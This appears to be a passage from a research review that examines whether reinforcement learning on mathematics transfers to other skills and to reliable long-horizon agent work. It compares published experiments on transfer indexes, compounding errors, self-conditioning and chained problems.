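The long task with a check is the most useful test, but only if it requires learning. A model could rebuild a standard program over several weeks using what it already knew. A better test would put a model and a new hire in the same unfamiliar company and compare how much each improves between the first week and the eighth. If the person improves much more on tasks that a program can score, a missing check can't be the whole explanation.

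Patel now expects models to match the best AI researchers while they are still poor at most ordinary jobs, and then to catch up in those jobs soon afterwards, because he thinks automated research will compress years of progress into one. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees with only part of this. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering that large training runs require, which will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

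## What happens to other skills when a model is trained on mathematics

If training on mathematics builds a general ability, a model trained only on mathematics should improve at other tasks too. Several teams have tested this on small open models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often raised scores on short written questions in other subjects, while training models to imitate worked solutions often lowered them. But training on puzzles or games produced similar gains, and some of the models may have learned mainly to give answers in a form that a program can grade.

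### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Huan and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, and trained copies of it on about 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. One copy learned by SFT from a larger model's solutions, and another by reinforcement learning. The team then gave both copies twelve benchmarks, including these six (scores in percent):

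| Test | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Agent planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

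Both copies became much better at contest mathematics and also improved on science and planning. They differed on coding, which only reinforcement learning improved, and on following instructions, where SFT lowered the score by 27 points. The label "agent planning" is too broad for ACPBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions about planning problems and never requires the model to carry out a plan.

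Some models gain far more in mathematics than others, so Huan and colleagues defined a **transferability index** to compare them. For each benchmark *b* in a group *g*, they express the gain as a fraction of the starting score and average these fractions over the group's *n* benchmarks. They then divide by the same average for mathematics:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b \in g}\frac{\text{after}_b - \text{before}_b}{\text{before}_b}, \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{math}}}$$

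An index of 100 means the other skills grew as much as mathematics did, relative to where they started. A negative index means they got worse.

Among the four tasks that need little reasoning, the copy trained by reinforcement learning improved most on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage. Its score there rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 1.82. Its relative gains on the other three were 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, so the average for the group is 0.516. Its average relative gain on the four mathematics benchmarks was 1.759. Dividing the first average by the second and multiplying by 100 gives an index of 29.3, compared with −41.2 for the SFT copy.

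This example also shows that the index gives too much weight to tasks with low starting scores. CoQA supplies 88% of the total gain in its group, and without it the index would be 4.6. ACPBench has the same effect on the group that contains coding, science and planning. Calculated from the published scores, that group's index is about 84 after reinforcement learning (the paper prints 79.6) and about 86 after SFT (the paper prints 68.6). Without ACPBench, the reinforcement learning figure falls to 15. By this measure, the gains from the two methods carried over about equally well to other reasoning tasks, even though SFT made the model worse at programming.

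The index is also inflated for models that learn little mathematics, because it divides by their gain in mathematics. A third copy, trained to imitate solutions that the larger model wrote in its non-thinking mode, reached only 16.0% on AIME 2024, but its index for other reasoning tasks was 741.5.

Huan and colleagues also applied the index to more than 20 open models. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models they list had a negative index, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. On other reasoning tasks, eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index. The models differ in size, starting point and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, but the results agree with those of the controlled experiment. The harm from imitating solutions falls mostly on skills such as following instructions and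 answering simple questions.

### Why imitation may do more damage

A model that imitates another model's solutions also copies wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own text, so it can succeed with smaller changes. To measure the changes, Huan and colleagues had each trained copy write responses and checked how highly the original model would have ranked each token. The ranks differed by 0.98 places on average after reinforcement learning, and by 10.6 places for the copy that had imitated non-thinking solutions.

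One test prompt asked for a resignation email to a boss, with a title in double angle brackets. In the reinforcement learning model's response, 14 tokens had changed rank, including "formally" and an angle bracket. In the SFT model's response, 158 had changed rank, including many cases of "Wait", "Alternatively" and "check", which are habits from contest mathematics.

These measurements show that SFT changed the model more than reinforcement learning did, but imitation may not be the only reason. Huan and colleagues used a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each change to the parameters) fifty times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning, and a higher rate would by itself change the model more. They report no run with equal rates, and such a run might be impractical because the two methods usually need different settings.

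Part of the damage may also come from answering in the wrong format. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text contains invented facts, so guessing yes or no would score about 50%. The SFT copy scored 2.3%. Forgetting facts can't explain a score that far below chance, but the model could get one by writing a long deliberation when the grading program requires a one-word answer.

### A second team finds smaller gains

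In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the same Qwen model with nearly the same problems and settings. They also ran it on Gemma-3-12B-IT, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The table gives the change in percentage points after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
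|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | +42.7 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Agent planning (ACPBench) | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | Not tested | −8.2 | +9.3 |

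For Qwen, coding and science improved again, but the coding gain was half as large as before and the science gain a third as large. The earlier small gains in following instructions and spotting invented facts became losses. In mathematics, the SFT copy scored 63.0% on AIME 2024 and the reinforcement learning copy 33.1% in the new experiment, whereas Huan and colleagues had found the two nearly equal.

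The two experiments found different gains on ACPBench mostly because their starting scores differed. The same untrained model scored 10.7% in the 2025 experiment and 54.3% in the 2026 one. Since 10.7% is worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions, the grading program probably couldn't read many of the model's answers in 2025. If so, much of the 54.7-point gain in 2025 came from answering in a readable form, and the 11.8-point gain in 2026 is a better estimate of how much the model's planning improved.

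Gemma is a weaker test of transfer than it looks because its AIME 2024 score rose by only 2.5 points, leaving little new mathematical skill to carry over. Its results still show that gains in one model may not appear in another trained on the same problems.

#### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by dividing reasoning into two stages, in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. In their theory, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that earned rewards in training, and these preferences carry over to new problems that resemble the training problems. If the model keeps its skill at carrying out each strategy, the chance that it picks one that works on a new problem becomes

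$$P(\text{working strategy}) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where *S* is the set of strategies that training favours for such a problem, *M* is the set that would actually work, and π₀ is the probability that the original model would choose a strategy from the given set.

Suppose that on some new kind of problem the original model derives a formula 20% of the time, looks for a pattern in small cases 20% of the time, and simulates the process step by step the other 60%. Suppose also that training on mathematics favours the first two methods equally, and the model stops simulating. Its chance of deriving a formula rises from 20% to 0.2/0.4, or 50%, which helps if only a formula works. Its chance of simulating falls from 60% to zero, which hurts if only simulation works.

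SFT is riskier in this theory because it favours only the strategies in the demonstrations. If the larger model always solved problems by looking for patterns, the trained model would stop deriving formulas, even though formulas would also have given correct answers in training.

The theory describes an idealised model trained to its limit, and real training runs stop much earlier. To look for the effect in practice, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses per question from Qwen before and after training, on 240 questions, and had a language model label the strategy in each. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 responses to the same question.

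This doesn't show that training created new strategies. A strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. The theory can't rule out new strategies either, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies.

Training on mathematics made Qwen more reliable on both AIME 2024 and BoxNet, but it extended the range of problems the model could solve only on BoxNet. On AIME 2024, training doubled the success rate on a single attempt. With 1,024 attempts per problem, however, the trained model solved 83% of the problems at least once, compared with 90% for the original model. On BoxNet, a computer-generated task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with a single attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

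### What practice on other subjects does

Neither team trained a comparison copy on another subject alone, but three other studies did.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and puzzles. After training on a mixture of contest problems and a number game, the model's average puzzle score rose from 9.1% to 22.4% and its average coding score fell from 67.5% to 64.2%. They conclude that mathematical training helps with puzzles through shared logical reasoning and often hurts coding.

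The loss in coding is hard to interpret because scores on two coding benchmarks moved in opposite directions. After training on contest problems alone, the model's score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP. Both benchmarks test the writing of short programs, so we'd expect a general loss of programming skill to lower both scores. The format of the prompt may matter more than a loss of skill. One copy of the model that Li and colleagues trained on puzzles scored 3.0%, 51.8% or 64.4% on MBPP, depending only on the standard text placed around each question.

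Format may also account for much of the gain in puzzles. The untrained model solved only 0.3% of the logic-grid puzzles in the Zebra test. Training on contest mathematics raised this to 21.5%, but training on code raised it to 31.2%. Li and colleagues also started from a version that had already learned to follow instructions. That version scored 31.5%, and training it on contest mathematics lowered the score slightly.

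The other puzzle test gives better evidence for transfer. In "knights and knaves" puzzles, each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out which characters lie. Training on contest problems raised the base model's score from 17.9% to 26.7% and the instruction-tuned version's score from 10.1% to 25.0%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, seem to disagree, reporting that performance on logic and puzzles hardly benefits from training on other subjects. They trained the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. After training on mathematics, its score on knights and knaves puzzles rose from 21.3% to 30.3%, almost exactly the nine-point gain Li and colleagues found for their untrained model. The two teams compared that gain with different things. It is large relative to the starting score but small relative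 to the gain from training directly on the puzzles, which raised the score to 97.7%. On a broader set of puzzles, training on mathematics raised the score from 2.1% to 5.9%, while direct training raised it to 29.0%.

Training on mathematics raised the GPQA score from 10.7% to 19.6%, which is why Yang and colleagues call scientific reasoning moderately transferable. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, so the gain doesn't show that the model reasons better about science.

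The order of training also mattered, because a skill learned early could be lost in later training. A model trained first on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, but further training on mathematics reduced its score to 25.4%, about the level of chance. When mathematics came first and science second, the score was 40.8%.

Yang and colleagues also found that, in the opposite direction, training on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of contest problems, by 24.2 points, nearly as much as the 25.7 points gained from training on mathematics itself. They suggest that Qwen's original training included so much mathematics that almost any reinforcement learning could bring out its mathematical ability. If so, gains after a short run of mathematical training may also come from skills the model already had.

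#### Games, mathematics and code compared

The fairest comparison between subjects is in *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 360 game tasks that show the playing field as a grid of text characters. The team trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the same algorithm and learning rate. One practised on 100 games, one on 100 difficult mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. All three then answered 3,100 computer-generated questions from Reasoning Gym, which none of the models had practised on.

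| Practice | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | |
| Code | 59.0% | +2.9 |
| Mathematics | 62.3% | +6.3 |
| Games | 63.5% | +7.4 |

Training on mathematics helped about twice as much as training on code, so the subject seems to matter. But training on games helped at least as much as mathematics, even though in a game the model acts and sees the result instead of writing a single answer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that proofs and contest problems are especially good for learning general reasoning.

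The ranking of games and mathematics is uncertain. The gap is 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0, but the interval accounts only for the choice of test questions. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained just one copy of the model on each subject, so a second run might reverse the order. These results allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, whereas with limits of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, the mathematics copy did best.

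Some of the gain probably came from finishing within the token limit. The untrained model hit the limit in 22.6% of its responses, compared with 6.5% for the copy trained on games. The other two kinds of training also reduced the number of unfinished responses. Learning to finish within the limit is useful, but it is a much narrower skill than the planning and self-correction that a long project needs.

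### Mathematics on a web page

All the mathematical training described so far used plain text. Amazon's *Portable Reasoning* tried something closer to an agentic task. It placed questions from standard benchmarks on web pages, where the model had to read the page, click on a box and type its answer.

The model did much worse on questions presented on a web page than on the same questions given as text. On GSM8K, its accuracy was high in text but collapsed on the web page. Its output would describe the input box and state that it was about to type the answer, but skip the working. This is evidence against automatic transfer, because changing the interface was enough to stop the model from solving problems it could solve as text.

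Amazon then applied reinforcement learning to a few thousand mathematics questions on such pages, rewarding the model only when it submitted the right answer. Amazon reports that after roughly one pass through the questions, the gap between the model's performance on text and on web pages shrank drastically. The model also improved on a web-page version of MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects such as history, law and medicine. Amazon gives no scores, so we can't tell how large either gain was.

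Amazon takes the second improvement as a sign that the model had become better at reasoning in interactive settings. But the training and the MMLU test covered different subjects using the same interface, so the model may only have learned to think before typing into a text box. Practice on history questions might have taught it that too, so mathematics may have had little to do with the improvement.

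Two further copies of the model could separate these explanations:

- One would practise the same mathematics questions as plain text. If it improved as much on the web-page version of MMLU, the mathematics would be responsible.
- The other would practise on web pages with questions from another subject. If it improved as much, the interaction would be responsible.

If neither copy improved much, the combination would be the cause. Amazon reports no such controls, but the combination is the more likely cause because the model could already reason well in text and lacked only the habit of doing so on a page.

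Amazon then added a longer stage of reasoning practice before training its agents on ordinary web tasks. In its examples, an agent with this extra stage checked for pop-up windows and looked at the relevant part of a page before answering. When asked to count the reviews containing a certain word, an agent trained directly on web tasks scrolled aimlessly and ended with an error, while the agent with the extra stage searched methodically. But the added stage also included programming, charts, tables and science questions, and Amazon doesn't say whether the two agents had the same total amount of training. Its account supports giving agents some practice on checkable questions first, but doesn't show that they should be mathematical questions.

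### Why a correlation can't settle the matter

The leading models are often good at both mathematics and agentic tasks, as in METR's comparison of fields. But newer models also tend to be larger and to be trained on more text and on both kinds of task, so this pattern would appear even if neither skill helped the other.

Comparing versions of a single model removes most of these differences. Cheng and colleagues tested four versions of Qwen3-14B, and the usual pattern reversed on two of their benchmarks.

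| Version of Qwen3-14B | Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | Using software tools (ToolUse) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% | 30.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 33.1% | 22.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code | 46.2% | 20.6% |
| SFT on mathematics | 63.0% | 4.1% |

The better a version was at mathematics, the worse it was at using tools. Four versions are too few to establish a rule, and reinforcement learning on Gemma raised both scores. The ToolUse test also capped responses at 4,096 tokens, which may have penalised versions that had learned to reason at length. Even so, the table shows that a correlation across released models can be misleading, because a released model's practice with tools could hide any harm done by its mathematical training.

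Of the two versions in the middle rows, the second had also practised on 5,000 programming problems, and it scored 13 points higher on contest mathematics. Training on code may therefore have improved mathematics more than training on mathematics improved code, although we can't be sure from one run of each. Someone who knew only that released models were good at both could easily assume the opposite.

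### How much these experiments tell us about long work

The models in the controlled experiments have 4 to 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models. A larger model might learn more general skills from the same training, or it might already have the skills that a smaller model gains from it.

The training runs were short as well. Huan and colleagues trained for 140 steps and Cheng and colleagues for 200, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to their scores, which can be used to estimate roughly how much more training would help. For Qwen, each doubling of the steps added about 5.4 points on AIME 2024 but only 1.1 points on LiveCodeBench. At that rate, a run as long as R1-Zero's would add only 6 or 7 more points to the coding score. Cheng and colleagues continued their runs to 350 steps to test such forecasts, and found them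 much less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

How much a model gains also depends on its earlier training. The largest gains came from base models, which had learned only to predict text and often failed to answer in the required form. Developers of leading models have usually fixed that problem in earlier training. Gemma, which had already had such training, gained little outside mathematics except in reading comprehension and on a few tests of tool use and coding.

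The practice problems were also short compared with the proofs that OpenAI's researchers have in mind. Both teams that trained the 14-billion-parameter model limited responses to about 16,000 tokens, and most of the problems were at the level of school contests. If a model learns to stay on course only by working on problems for hours, these experiments would not have detected that effect. The modest results are therefore evidence against broad transfer from short mathematical practice, but much weaker evidence about transfer from long practice.

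The tests were short as well. Most were single questions with a definite answer, such as AIME problems, for which contestants have about 12 minutes each. The test closest to real work, in Creus Castanyer and colleagues' study, gave the model up to 50 turns to fix a fault in existing software. The copy trained on games fixed 7.2% of the faults in one set, down from 9.6% before training, and 8.9% in a harder set, up from 8.0%. Neither change was statistically clear, although this copy had gained seven points on Reasoning Gym. The team didn't report results on this test for the copy trained on mathematics, and none of the other studies measured how mathematical practice affects work that would take a person a full day.

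## Whether longer reasoning means longer reliable execution

A model that can do every step of a long task may still fail the task, because one mistake in a thousand steps can be enough. If practice on hard proofs builds a general ability, as OpenAI's researchers expect, strong mathematical reasoners should stay reliable over long sequences of simple steps without having practised on them. Several teams have tested this, mostly on models from 2025. Their results suggest that reasoning before each answer helps a lot, but that practice on single mathematics problems does little to improve performance on chains of problems.

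### How errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps it completes half the time:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without error when *p* is 99%, and 693 when it is 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy can greatly extend this length. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% hardly shows on a test of single questions, but it doubles the length to 138 steps. A model's time horizon could therefore keep doubling while its scores on short tests seemed to level off. But many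 jobs need better than even odds. For a 90% chance of success, a model with 99% accuracy per step can manage only about 10 steps.

Suppose a check after every step catches 90% of errors and never rejects good work, and the model redoes a rejected step until the check accepts it. Out of 1,000 first attempts at 99% accuracy, 990 are right, and the check catches nine of the ten errors and misses one. About one accepted step in 990 is then wrong, and the model completes a 687-step task half the time. With only one retry per step, that length falls to 636 steps. The check helps almost as much as cutting the model's error rate tenfold.

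Lean catches practically every invalid step, but checks on other work are weaker. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to find the step at which an agent's run had gone wrong. Accuracy was 63.2% on short scientific runs but at most 26.8% on long software runs. The models were much better at telling whether a run had failed at all. These results make a check that catches 90% of errors look optimistic for software, although finding an error afterwards isn't the same as catching it when it happens. A check that caught 27% of errors would extend the 69 steps only to 94.

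The calculation also assumes that retries use up nothing needed for later steps. This is roughly true of a proof, but when GPT-6 Astra controlled robots in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), each attempt to recover from a slip used some of a limited number of moves, leaving fewer for the rest of the task.

### Why real errors aren't independent

Multiplying per-step success rates underestimates how often a model completes long tasks if errors cluster in the same runs. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on average, but half of its runs are perfect and the other half have 98% accuracy per step. It then completes 69 steps 62% of the time, rather than the 50% the formula predicts, and 693 steps 50% of the time, rather than 0.1%. The formula also underestimates success when a model repairs its errors, or when an error does no lasting harm, as with the many false starts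 in the unit distance run.

In other cases the formula overestimates reliability. One error may make the next more likely, accuracy may drop as the text gets longer, or the task may need a skill that no single step requires, such as remembering an earlier result. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, therefore treats independent errors only as a baseline for comparison. It cites evidence that coding agents show measurable signs of trouble before they fail, and that failures cluster at a particular stage of a run. It concludes that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which will go wrong.

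### Following a plan that someone else has made

A model may fail a long task because it plans badly, because it lacks knowledge, or because it slips while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that leaves only the last possibility. Each model gets a dictionary that assigns each of a set of common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, a model given "apple" and then "chair" should answer 12 and then 7.

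The team first tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger models stayed accurate for much longer. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That would correspond to an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn if errors were independent, but accuracy fell as the runs went on.

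To find out why accuracy fell, the team replaced the earlier answers in the model's history with correct ones, or with a mixture containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even after an entirely correct history, the models did worse than on the first turn, so the length of the text was part of the problem. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did. Sinha and colleagues call this **self-conditioning**. A model that has learned to continue a text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a correct history but still did worse after a faulty one.

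The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before answering. They were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This supports OpenAI's researchers up to a point, since the models had presumably not practised this particular task. But there are two possible explanations. The training may have shifted the models away from continuing the text and towards answering correctly. Or the set-up may have helped by deleting a model's reasoning after each turn, so that the model starts each turn afresh. Models without this training also did better when the team removed the earlier turns from view, which supports the second explanation. Prompting those models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

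The team also measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Among models that could reason, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, the large gap between GPT-5 and Claude would reflect a small difference in accuracy per step, with GPT-5 making one mistake in about 9,750 steps and Claude one in about 1,940. Taking the most common of several answers helped only a little, so more attempts were no substitute for longer reasoning.

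Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. A real agent chooses among many possible actions, and more than one plan may be correct. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including one based on online shopping.

### Chains of mathematics problems

Two teams linked ordinary mathematics problems into harder sequences, in which each problem needs the answer to the one before. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) used school word problems. In the first problem of one chain, a babysitter who charges $12 an hour earns $10 for 50 minutes' work. In the second, a girl is saving for a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the price and her relatives give her $45, so she is $5 short. The third uses that 5 as the number of pages in each letter a man writes to two friends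 twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year. A mistake in the first problem makes the final answer wrong even if all the later reasoning is correct.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-HORIZON*, did the same with contest problems by replacing a number in each problem after the first with the previous answer plus a constant. If the first answer is 12 and the second problem contains the number 20, the 20 becomes "the first answer plus 8". A model that gets the first answer right therefore faces the original second problem. A chain counts as solved only if every answer is right.

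The table compares the results with a rough prediction made by multiplying the model's average score on single problems. The last row comes from Motwani and colleagues, and the other rows come from Lu and colleagues.

| Model | Problems | Score on one problem | Chain length | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
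| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 82.8% | 2 | 69% | 35.1% |

Most of the models did far worse than predicted. Motwani and colleagues describe the shortfall with a second factor, for skills that only chains require. For the pairs in the last row, that factor is 0.351/0.685, or about 0.51, so the model solved about half as many pairs as predicted. The shortfall can vary even when a model's scores on single problems barely change. Qwen3-235B scored nearly the same on single problems from the 2024 and 2025 contests, but its results on chains almost matched the prediction for 2024 and were far below it for 2025.

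Lu and colleagues found that most errors came from solving the individual problems, and few from passing an answer to the next. Models wrote too much about the early problems and sometimes stopped before reaching the last ones. They often reconsidered the problem they were working on, but in more than half of the problems they never looked back at an earlier one, so they couldn't correct mistakes they had made there.

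#### Training on chains

Lu and colleagues also trained copies of R1-Qwen-7B by reinforcement learning, some on single contest problems and some on chains. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Training | AIME 2024, one problem | AIME 2024, chain of two | MATH500, one problem | MATH500, chain of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.3 | 16.4 | 93.6 | 11.8 |
| Single problems | 57.9 | 16.7 | 95.6 | 8.4 |
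| Chains of two | 65.4 | 34.1 | 95.4 | 21.4 |
| Chains of four | 62.9 | 34.8 | 94.6 | 50.6 |

Training on single problems raised the AIME score by almost ten points but hardly changed the score on pairs. This is evidence against the idea that better mathematical reasoning also makes models more reliable. Training on chains of four raised the score on chains of eight from 12% to 51%, not far below the 64% that multiplication predicts, and also helped with single AIME problems. Part of the gain may come from better pacing, because models trained on chains wrote shorter answers and divided their effort more evenly.

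Motwani and colleagues got a similar result with their smaller model. Training on single problems raised its score on pairs from 35% to 39%, while training on single problems and then pairs raised it to 56%. They then lengthened the chains one problem at a time, up to five. Training only on chains of five brought no improvement, because the model solved just 3.6% of them at the start, too few to learn much from.

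This step-by-step practice also improved the model's performance on harder mathematics, puzzles from Reasoning Gym and tests with very long inputs. The largest gain on the harder mathematics benchmarks was a factor of 2.06, although doubling a small model's score on a test as hard as AIME may add only a few points.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested the effect of task length by itself. The researchers built versions of a task with the same rules and the same kind of decision at each step, but different numbers of required actions. Greater length alone was enough to make training unstable. The agents had trouble finding successful sequences, and it was hard to tell which actions had led to success. Training on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation went better when one action could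 combine several steps or when the researchers split the goal into subgoals. Agents trained on shorter tasks could then often handle longer ones without further training.

This seems to conflict with the finding that practice on single mathematics problems doesn't help with chains of them. A likely explanation is that a single problem gives no practice at using an earlier answer, whereas even a short puzzle requires a sequence of moves. If so, a model must practise every skill that a long task needs, but perhaps not at full length.

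### Losing track of an exact state

A second ICML paper describes a limit that more reasoning did not remove. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked models to track the exact state of a puzzle or program through a series of changes. Accuracy was 78% after 10 changes, 34% after 30 and under 10% after 50. It fell to one half after 19 to 31 changes. If the error rate had stayed constant, 78% accuracy after 10 changes would have dropped only to 47% after 30 and 29% after 50, so the error rate must have risen.

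The three researchers assume that the error rate grows steadily with each change. The chance of being right after *m* changes is then at most

$$\exp\left(-m\varepsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L}\right)$$

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start and γ/*L* is the amount it grows per change. The second term increases with the square of *m*, so long sequences fail much sooner than they would at a constant rate.

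They attribute the limit to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text, and regard the limit as part of the design. As evidence, they report that further training raised accuracy by only 0.9 points and that a prompt to reason longer raised it by only 0.8. But DeepSeek-R1, one of the models they tested, could add up more than 100 numbers in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, and GPT-5 could add up more than 2,000. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap, because a model can add numbers in any order and combine subtotals, whereas the order of the swaps determines where the ball ends up. The limit of 19 to 31 changes therefore applies to certain kinds of task and not to long reasoning in general.

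Tools also made a large difference. GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4.5 scored between 28% and 42% by reasoning alone and between 90% and 94% when they could hand the tracking to an exact program. For an agent with a computer, the limit matters mainly for things no program tracks, such as which colleagues have agreed to which parts of a plan.

### How agents fail on longer tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tested GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on HORIZON, a set of more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They made tasks longer either by inserting necessary steps, such as a permission check, or by joining several tasks into one. Across more than 3,100 rollouts, success rates held steady or fell gradually at first as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came early on websites and with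 the robot, and later in operating systems and databases. Some of this decline would come simply from multiplying the success rates of the joined tasks. A model that completes each task 80% of the time would complete three joined tasks 51% of the time and five 33%.

Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven classes. A long proof gives a model practice at avoiding only some of them.

| Class of failure | Example from an agent task | Does it arise in a long proof? |
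|---|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails, and the agent carries on as if it had worked | Rarely, since the axioms don't change and Lean reports errors |
| Instruction | The agent makes up its own definition of a "churned" customer | Rarely, if the theorem is precise |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table records a creation date | Yes, when a model uses a theorem whose conditions don't hold |
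| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished | Yes, but the model can start again |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent filters for new goods and later chooses a renewed one | Yes, when a model overlooks a condition |
| Accumulated errors | An early table includes deleted records, and later analyses reuse it | Yes |
| Memory limitation | Earlier figures no longer fit in the text the agent can read | Yes |

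Wang and colleagues report that planning and memory problems become dominant as tasks get longer, and OpenAI has described one of its own long-running models forgetting instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't solve these problems, but their evidence for that is thin because they compared models from a single generation. They also used a language model to classify the failures and checked its labels against a person's on only 40 rollouts.

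Combining different kinds of step can cause failures even when a task has only two steps. In *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that need one commonsense step and one arithmetic step. One question lists a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and asks how many items belong in a cabinet for electrical equipment. The solver must recognise that the drill, cords and leaf blower are electrical, then add 1, 3 and 1.

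The team tested 61 models and gave detailed results for 16 of them. On average, these 16 got both steps right separately in 80% of cases but answered only 51% of the full questions correctly. People without special training scored 79% on the separate steps and 83% on the full questions. The models' gap almost disappeared on older benchmarks whose two steps were both arithmetic or both factual.

Reasoning models did no better. The average gap, calculated from the published scores, was 27 points for models trained to follow instructions, 28 for reasoning models trained by supervised fine-tuning and 32 for those trained by reinforcement learning. The groups differ in size and starting point, so these averages can't show that reasoning training widened the gap. Alazraki and colleagues also examined neurons in two small models. The neurons that mattered for the full question overlapped substantially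 with those used for arithmetic and hardly at all with those used for common sense, which suggests that the models treated the whole question as arithmetic.

### Which results hold for models from 2026

By late November 2026, only the most general of these findings had clearly reappeared in tests of the newest models. The others describe models from 2025 or earlier and may not hold for newer ones.

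| Finding | Models in the original tests | Repeated on models from 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer | GPT-5 and Claude 4 models | Yes, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 |
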